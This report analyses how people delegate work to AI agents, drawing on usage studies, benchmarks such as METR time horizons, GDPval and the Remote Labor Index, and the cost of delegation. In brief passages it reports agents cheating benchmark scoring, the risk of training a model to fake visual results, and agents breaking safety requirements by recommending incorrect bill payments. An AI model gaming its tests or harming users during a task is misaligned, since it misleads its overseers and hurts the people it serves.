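The study found that individual Codex users were delegating larger tasks. The share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, it rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated the times from the text of the conversations. The sample was 0.1 per cent of individual accounts, drawn only from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data.

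To check the estimates, the researchers ran the same model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The model tended to estimate longer times than those solvers needed, as expected given that they are competitive programmers. It can evidently tell hard tasks from easy ones. But contest problems are short and self-contained, so the check can't confirm that a task the model rates at eight hours would take a person a full day.

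The share of users with at least one request over the eight-hour line could also rise because people send more requests, since each one is another chance to cross it. But if everyone sends three times as many requests of the same kind, the share can at most triple. It rose about twelvefold (25.6 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 12), so volume alone could explain the rise only if the average user sent at least twelve times as many requests within five months. That seems unlikely, so most of the rise probably reflects a shift towards bigger tasks. Individual people may not have changed their habits, because Codex was gaining users quickly and many of those in the May sample were new.

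A request for a day's work doesn't show whether Codex finished it or worked unsupervised. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour. Users seem to assign the main task first and then send smaller corrections, so a long task may still involve a lot of supervision.

### Delegated and shared work

Anthropic has also tracked since January 2025 whether people hand Claude a whole task or work on it together. It calls a conversation "directive" if the user gives a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Directive conversations and those in which the user mainly passes back corrections ("make it more casual") together count as automation. Conversations in which the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude or has her own work checked count as augmentation. The figures for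 Anthropic's chat product, Claude.ai, are:

| Share of conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | about 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | about 47% | 52% |

When the directive share reached 39 per cent, Anthropic concluded that users were entrusting Claude with more autonomy. Three months later, more than half of that rise had reversed. The January 2026 *Economic Index* report (Anthropic, 2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Anthropic still saw a longer trend towards automation, though that rests on three measurements, each from a sample of about a week. The next report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), found that augmentation had risen slightly again in a week of data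 from February 2026.

The chat data are a poor measure of overall delegation because work has been moving out of chat. After August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 per cent in the developer interface, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. If people move the tasks they most want to delegate to an agent, the remaining chats will look more collaborative even as total delegation grows. This may also explain why people who had used Claude for six months or more were less likely than newer users to send directive requests in chat, while experienced users of Claude Code used automatic approval more. Nobody has followed the same people across both products to check.

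A directive request doesn't always give Claude autonomy. "Translate this document" delegates the whole task, but the text largely determines what Claude must do. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic used a different measure, which rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. Translations and calculations scored lowest, and apps, games and presentations scored highest. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in February, when automation fell slightly but Claude's autonomy rose slightly.

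The June report also found that Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used the products for different things. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users more often choose the strongest models, but the difference was still 0.26 points when both groups used Claude Sonnet.

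### Testing the deployment overhang

That last comparison supports part of Anthropic's claim of a deployment overhang. If the same model gets more freedom in one product than in another, its ability can't be the only limit on that freedom. But people choose their product, and those who write blog posts in a coding tool are probably unusual.

Anthropic based its original case on two findings. The first was that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps at model releases. Jellyfish's later data do show some jumps. After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, the longest turns on that model went above 150 minutes. By late April 2026 they had settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of the previous model, Opus 4.6. Jellyfish concludes that new models extend how long agents run, but its figures fit a temporary effect, in which people try a new model on long jobs and then return to roughly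 what they did before.

Anthropic also found that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this as a sign of overhang, but a better model would produce both changes even if people had always given it as much autonomy as it could handle. Showing an overhang would require evidence that the sessions would have gone just as well with fewer interventions. An experiment could give agents more autonomy for randomly chosen users and compare the results, but neither company's study did this.

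Comparing turn length with METR's time horizon can't show how large the overhang is, because only the horizon is measured in human working time. An agent that used its full ability to do five hours of human work in twenty minutes would record only a twenty-minute turn. Johnston and colleagues estimate task length in human time, so their figures are a better match for the horizon. By their estimates, the overhang looks much smaller among ambitious users. In May 2026, a quarter of individual Codex users asked for at least one task of eight hours or more. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, although models had improved by then. If there is a large overhang, it is in everyday requests.

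Everyday requests may be short because much of people's work consists of small tasks, and a model's ability to work alone for hours doesn't help someone who wants one line of code changed. METR's horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which few people would accept for work that goes to a customer. People who keep requests short for these reasons aren't underusing the agent, and more experience or better settings wouldn't change their behaviour much.

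The time people have to check results is another limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the agents Anthropic's employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), the time spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

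Press accounts of the same study disagree about how much time agents spend waiting for people. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of session time this way. In the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays come from waiting for a person. If delays took up a quarter of a session, the Fortune figure would mean that agents wait for people only 20 per cent of the time. Forecasters should check the study itself before using either number.

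How quickly the overhang closes depends on which limit applies. If people are just unfamiliar with agents, autonomy should rise with practice, and it can rise quickly. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20 per cent to 75 per cent within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. If the limit is how much attention people can give, autonomy will grow only as fast as they find ways to check an agent's work with less effort or decide to check less of it. Anthropic's employees seem to have reached that limit, but most Codex users outside OpenAI never run two agents at once and probably have not.

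## Judging whether skill at coding carries over to other work

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from coding tools, so a forecast for law firms or design studios depends on whether models generalise from software to other work. If they do, one advance can make agents useful in many occupations at once, but if each kind of work needs its own training, agents will spread sector by sector.

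Whether skill at coding carries over to other work makes a large difference to a forecast of how fast agents spread. For example, there might be ten sectors of equal size, in each of which agents take three years to reach half the firms once they become usable there. If agents become usable in every sector at once, half of all firms have them after three years. If one sector opens each year and adoption in each follows the same symmetrical S-curve, agents reach half of all firms seven and a half years after the first one opens.

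### Why software came first

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Coding suits this method because a computer can do the scoring. A developer who wants a function that sorts invoices by date can run the same tests on ten thousand attempts without paying anyone to read them. Tests also help the agent once it is in use, since it can run its own code, read the error message and try again. Software work is also already digital, so the agent can open nearly everything it needs.

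Work other than coding is much harder to score reliably. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tests agents on freelance projects such as ring designs and floor plans, and people judge the results. Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace those people with an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers tuned the AI judge until it accepted about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models, as the human judges had. But it accepted far too much work from two newer models. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for the human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent.

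For example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which today's agents do badly. Using an agent as the judge in reinforcement learning would therefore risk training an AI model to fake pictures.

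### Two views of generalisation

Some researchers expect training on many varied tasks to produce general skill. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the case for slow progress, includes their argument that a model with superhuman coding ability may have picked up broader abilities, such as planning and keeping track of a long job, and could then improve quickly in other fields with little feedback from them. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to. They argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work, and not only tasks like those in its training, would probably have the general abilities to learn new jobs as they appeared, though no existing model is close to that level.

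Some evidence suggests that models improve across many kinds of work at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does. They found that progress was mostly broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their result provides little evidence about design, video or work inside specialised software.

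Broad gains also don't prove that coding skill carried over. AI companies can train models directly on spreadsheets, legal memos and slide decks, and they rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which parts produced an improvement. A clean test would take two copies of a model, train one further on code alone, and compare them on other work. Without such a test, a forecaster can say that office skills are improving alongside coding, but should be slow to assume the same for a sector that no company has trained for.

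Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, argued the opposite in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who excels at programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but goes on to a less successful career than a friend who practised for 100. Patel argued the same year that models are hard to use as employees because they don't learn on the job. A new bookkeeper who is corrected for misfiling a supplier's invoices in March gets them right in April, while a model normally hasn't changed in that time.

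Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect slow progress sector by sector, which is that the lessons of many fields can be learned only through real use. Second Thoughts compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took some twenty years to develop because engineers had to check each stage in field trials. Also, much of what a good employee knows is unwritten, so no training set contains it.

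The best reply to Patel is that a firm can write down what an agent can't remember, such as the supplier's filing rule, in instructions that the agent opens each time. Nearly all of OpenAI's own Codex users work with such reusable instructions. But someone has to notice the mistake and put the rule into words, which is difficult for unwritten know-how such as which client dislikes phone calls.

The best reply to Sutskever is that a developer pays to train a model once and every customer benefits, even if the model needs thousands of examples to learn what a trainee learns from ten. Poor generalisation would then slow the spread of agents mainly in sectors that are too small to repay the cost of training or where nobody can score the work reliably. Agents would still spread sector by sector, but they could reach several large sectors at around the same time.

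### Tests on whole pieces of work

Tests outside coding can't settle why models improve, but they show where agents are useful now. Three of the most informative differ a great deal in what they ask of an agent:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 240 freelance projects, mostly with visual or audio results | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 108 jobs on a desktop computer, most of them across several applications or services |
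| Time a person needs | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 | 7 hours on average | Median about 1.6 hours |
| Who judges | People compare the result with a professional's | Experts in the occupation compare unlabelled results | An automatic scorer checks the result |

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought past projects from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators judge each AI result, and it passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the professional's. The evaluators agreed on 94.4 per cent of judgements. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 6 of 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed 38 (15.8 per cent). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for the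 same model, a difference of less than one project.

Better models explain only part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same setup as Fable 5 but a budget of $50 a project instead of $150, because Fable 5 costs more per token. Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects, so a large part of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model.

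With only 240 projects, chance could move a score of 15.8 per cent by nearly five points either way, and only five projects separate Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists no model newer than Fable 5, so agents can probably do somewhat better by now.

The share of projects completed also overstates the share of the money earned. At launch, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects but earned 1.2 per cent of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it completed were worth about half as much as the average one.

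OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more conventional office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then ranked results from people and models without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess from a model's style. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts rated 47.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's results as good as the professional's or better. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties).

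In that same month the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent. Brand and Burnham suggest that the gap may arise because the freelance projects take longer or because models are generally weak at anything beyond text. Later results favour the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the index doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Agents finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, which holds reasonably well for code. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a time horizon of a given length that agents can do any job of that length in another sector.

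Agents often fail because they can't tell that their work is bad. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures in architecture, games and web design to this, since checking such work means looking at it closely or trying it out. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its office documents to images and inspect them, and made a few other changes, experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. This suggests that some of the gap between coding and other work will close as developers give agents ways to see their results, even without a breakthrough in generalisation.

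OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer through a long job. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) summarises the failures as losing track of constraints or intermediate results and not checking the outcome. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1. The partial score is the average over all tasks, and the strict score is the share of tasks with a perfect 1. An agent that scores 0.9 on every task gets 90 per cent on the partial measure and zero on the strict one. An agent that finishes half of the tasks perfectly and does nothing on the rest gets 50 per cent on both.

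The gap between partial and strict scores can be wide, as it is on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional computer work. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4 per cent but passes only 45.9 per cent of tasks. If a pass requires full marks, the tasks it failed averaged about 58 per cent. A job that is 58 per cent done may save an employer little time, because someone has to find the missing part. The strict score is therefore the better guide to what agents can deliver today, though the partial score gives useful advance notice because it rises earlier.

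In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that its flagship model leads in computer use. Such claims are hard to compare when developers run different versions of a test. For example, *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on 82 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 but lets the agent type commands as well as click, which most of the official comparison runs did not allow. The percentages in the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

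### What a high score would leave open

An agent that passed every project in the Remote Labor Index might still be unable to replace a freelancer, because the index excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. It also excludes physical work and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or communication between people.

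Both tests also give the agent a complete brief and all the files it needs, whereas a real employee often has to find out what the boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores would mean that people in these jobs spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as has happened in programming with coding agents.

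A count of wins also doesn't show how bad the losses are. If an agent matches the expert on 74 tasks out of 100, the other 26 might include clumsy slides or a wrong dose of medicine, and each counts the same. Good test results can fail to hold up in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

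### People without a coding background

The spread of agents depends on whether people outside software can direct them, as well as on the agents' own skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation, how well the user understood the task and whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure, "verified success", required hard evidence such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

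In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and everyone else 29 per cent. With partial success included, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. Users' understanding of the task, as rated by Claude, made a larger difference. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 per cent of the time, and others 5 to 7 per cent.

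There is good evidence that a coding background matters less than it did, but Anthropic's data probably overstate the change. People from other fields who choose to use a coding tool are unlikely to be typical of their profession, and some, such as scientists, may have programmed for years. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it or it corrected them, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value and subject, which reduces the problem of experts choosing different tasks but not the problem with the ratings.

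The study also shows less about generalisation than it seems to. A lawyer who has Claude write a script that flags missing clauses in contracts counts as a legal user, but the agent's work is still programming. Her success shows that more people can now get software made, but not that the agent can review the contracts itself.

Usage trends provide some evidence on that second point. Writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 per cent of Claude Code sessions over the seven months, and use outside software grew fastest among people in management, sales and legal jobs. Codex use has also grown faster among people who don't write software than among those who do. Growth alone is limited evidence, because small numbers can grow quickly and people may try an agent and then stop using it. But the five-point gap in verified success between software workers and others stayed the same while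 both groups improved, so the newcomers don't seem to have done worse than earlier users from outside software.

### A checklist for a sector

To judge how close a sector is to the point where agents become usable, a forecaster can work through these questions:

1. Can a computer, or a person in a few minutes, tell good work from bad? Accounts that must balance are close to software in this respect. An advertising film is not.
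2. Can an agent open the files and run the programs? Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux desktops that agents used in the Remote Labor Index, so they had to make do with substitutes.
3. Have practitioners judged agents on the sector's own work? Use the strict pass rate, and compare models only under the same time limit, budget and tools. If an AI did the judging, the true rate may be less than half the reported one.
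4. Does the score hold up when the brief is as vague as a real client's?
5. Do agents succeed at expensive projects as well as cheap ones?
6. Do people in the occupation keep coming back to agents for the occupation's central work, and not only for scripts?
7. How much harm can an unnoticed mistake do? Where it can injure someone, allow for years of field trials after the test scores look good.

The first and third questions deserve the most weight, because if a sector has no way to recognise good work, developers have little to train on and customers have little reason to trust the result.

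Brand and Burnham describe two tasks that show the difference. In the first, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment prepares a price quote from a spreadsheet. A colleague can check the prices in minutes, agents handle spreadsheets, and GDPval scores for similar work were already high in February 2026. The weak point is the fourth question, because in a real firm the agent would also have to find out which discount the customer expects. Agents are probably usable for quotes now in firms that keep their prices and discount rules in one place. The second task is to make a 3D model and five product animations for a set of earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours. A client can see at a glance whether the result is good, but agents still have trouble judging that themselves, and the best of them passed fewer than one in six projects in the Remote Labor Index. A studio might use an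 agent for rough drafts, but forecasters should wait for much higher pass rates on that kind of project before predicting that agents will deliver finished animations.

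## Working out which tasks are worth handing to an agent

Agents may be able to do a sector's work and still cost more than employees. Before it delegates a task, a firm has to count the price of the tokens, the cost of the agent's mistakes, and the time people spend finding them.

### The cost of one task

Having a person do a task costs their hourly wage times the hours it takes. The cost of using an agent includes its tokens, the time someone spends checking the result, and redoing work that fails the check. It also includes the chance that an error gets past the check, multiplied by the damage the error would do.

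Suppose an analyst who costs her firm $60 an hour needs four hours to write a monthly sales report, so each report costs $240. If an agent writes it, she spends half an hour checking it. Out of 100 reports, 80 pass her check and she redoes the other 20 from scratch. One of the 80 contains an error she missed, such as a wrong total that leads the firm to order too much stock, and the error costs $1,000.

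| Part of the agent's cost | Calculation | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | | $10 |
| Checking | 0.5 hours × $60 | $30 |
| Redoing rejected reports | 20% × $240 | $48 |
| Uncaught errors | 1% × $1,000 | $10 |
| Total | | $98 |

Delegation saves $142 a report. It costs $88 a report excluding uncaught errors, so those errors can add an average of up to $152 a report before the agent becomes as expensive as the analyst. With a 1 per cent chance of an uncaught error, the two cost the same when an error does $15,200 of damage. A wrong figure in an internal report will rarely cost that much, but one in a contract bid could.

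The analyst also makes mistakes, so comparing the agent with an employee who never errs makes delegation look worse than it is. If one in 200 of her own reports contains an equally costly error, only the difference between her error rate and the agent's should count against delegation. The break-even damage then rises to about $25,300, allowing for her errors in the 20 reports she redoes.

Writing the agent's instructions also takes time. Spending fifteen minutes on them would add $15 to the cost of the sales report and keep most of the saving, but it would remove almost all the saving on a task that takes a person twenty minutes.

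### How errors build up over a long task

If one mistake ruins a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Over 250 steps, roughly what agents need for an average task in OSWorld 2.0, its success rate falls to 8 per cent. To complete the 50-step task 80 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.55 per cent of the time.

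This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes one. Coding agents often find and fix their errors by running tests. For other tasks, a firm can add checkpoints, where a person or program checks the work before the agent continues.

Suppose the sales report takes 50 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success. If the analyst checks only at the end, she has to redo 39.5 per cent of reports. Redoing then costs an average of $95 a report, and the total cost is $145. If she instead checks after every ten steps and redoes only the stretch that went wrong, each stretch fails 9.6 per cent of the time and costs $48 to redo, so redoing costs about $23 a report. If each check takes ten minutes, checking costs $50 instead of $30, and the total falls to $93. Five checks cost less overall than one as long as each takes less than about twenty minutes.

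A checkpoint saves money only if the error is visible by then and the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible. For example, a person who reviews customer emails before the agent sends them can prevent harm rather than only limit it. Checks are also harder to place in work that can be judged only once it is finished, such as an advertising film.

### How METR measures time horizons

The success rate in the calculation depends heavily on the length of the task, and the best-known measurements of this come from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's set of more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as fast as they could. It then took the geometric mean of the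 successful times, an average that gives less weight to a single very slow attempt.

Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs for the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

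The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR replies that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

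A rough extrapolation from the two published figures for Opus 4.5 puts its horizon at about two minutes for 95 per cent success and seven seconds for 99 per cent, if success follows a logistic curve with task length on a logarithmic scale. Small errors in the curve would change these estimates a great deal. Still, they suggest that a firm that needs 99 per cent reliability without checking the work can't get it from a model with a five-hour horizon unless it chooses tasks carefully.

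Marcus's objection matters less where a person checks the work. At a 50 per cent success rate, the sales report would cost $170 instead of $98, which is still $70 less than having the analyst do it. An agent that fails half the time can therefore be worth using if its failures are quick to spot.

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate may complete some tasks every time and others never, so a firm can choose carefully which to hand over. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern also limits the value of trying again. If the agent completes the mixed tasks half the time, two-thirds of first failures come from tasks it never completes, and a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. For the sales report, a second attempt costs $40 in tokens and checking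 and saves $240 if it works, so on average it would only just repay its cost. A firm would gain more by finding out which of its tasks the agent always completes.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

The 50 per cent horizon has grown from seconds to days. The first five values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for Claude Mythos Preview is from METR in May 2026, and the last is from a METR update in November.

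| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (behind the first ChatGPT) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week |

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could put an upper limit on its ability. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older, but the interval is so wide that the jump could be partly chance. When METR added Mythos Preview,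 it warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year. The accounts don't give the model's success rate on the week-long tasks, though METR's headline figures normally use 50 per cent.

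METR also warns against applying its horizons to ordinary jobs. Its two-hour tasks are those that a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project may need much less time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived that the graph reveals almost nothing of substance. He takes some of his evidence from METR's own list of limitations, which includes that very few tasks penalize a single mistake. This is a serious gap for the cost comparison, because a time horizon helps to estimate how often an agent fails, but not how much damage a failure does or how likely a checker is to miss it.

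The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Delegating such work saves little time, even when tokens cost nothing, because a good check may take an expert nearly as long as the task.

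### Success on the tasks people choose

Usage records show how often agents succeed on tasks that people gave them. For its January 2026 *Economic Index* report, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether it had succeeded. In the developer interface, which mostly serves businesses, success fell from around 60 per cent on tasks of under an hour to about 45 per cent on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. Success fell more slowly in the chat product, where the line would cross 50 per cent at about 19 hours. METR's 50 per cent horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of these records, was two hours.

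Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. METR tests every model on the same tasks, whereas people bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage. In chat, people also break long tasks into smaller pieces and correct Claude along the way. Neither 3.5 nor 19 hours is therefore a safe guide to tasks that people have so far kept for themselves. The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation, and both figures rely on Claude's judgement of its own work. For the developer interface, Claude judged from a single request and its reply, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer job, so it may have misjudged some unfinished work.

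The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar figures for the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. With a 23 per cent success rate, the agent's sales report would cost about $235, hardly less than the analyst's own. At 46 per cent it would cost $180. A gain of that size can make a task worth delegating, although agents still fail more often than they succeed.

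Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The kind of work made more difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A firm that uses one success rate for all its work will delegate too much of some kinds and too little of others.

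In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task length on the time generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times longer.

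Naam is right that a firm shouldn't take its success rate from METR's chart, but his 80 per cent horizon is too strict for deciding what to delegate. An agent that needs one five-minute correction has not failed in any costly way. At $60 an hour, that correction costs $5, while redoing a six-hour task costs $360. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showed that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

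Errors that nobody notices are harder to measure. ShellBench tested agents on everyday office and personal tasks involving emails, receipts and out-of-date information. Agents failed more than a third of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. About 10 per cent of attempts with broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 per cent of cases.

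If 10 per cent of the reports that pass the analyst's check contained a hidden error of this kind, she would miss eight in every 100 reports instead of one. The agent's cost would rise to $168, and delegation would stop saving money once the damage from a missed error passed $1,900, rather than $15,200. A careful checker would catch some of these errors, and the test includes traps that a sales report may not. But the 1 per cent in the example is an assumption, and a firm has to check it, for instance by having a second person recheck a sample of accepted work.

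### Token prices and token bills

Even if the price of tokens falls, a firm's bill can rise because its agents use more of them. If the price halves while a firm moves from short questions to long tasks that use six times as many tokens, its bill per task triples. The longer task may still be a better deal if it replaces more of a person's time, so a rising bill doesn't by itself show that agents have become less worthwhile.

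The cost of using agents can grow quickly. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used over $600 worth of coding agents a day by mid-August 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that this rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day in October. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

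According to Infobae, each researcher was by then running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work a day. If that figure describes the same typical researcher, an hour of agent time costs about $53 at list prices ($2,400 ÷ 5.7 ÷ 8). At that rate, an agent costs almost as much per hour as the analyst in the example, but it is still cheaper overall if it works several times faster. If it took one hour to write the sales report, the total cost would be $141, well below $240.

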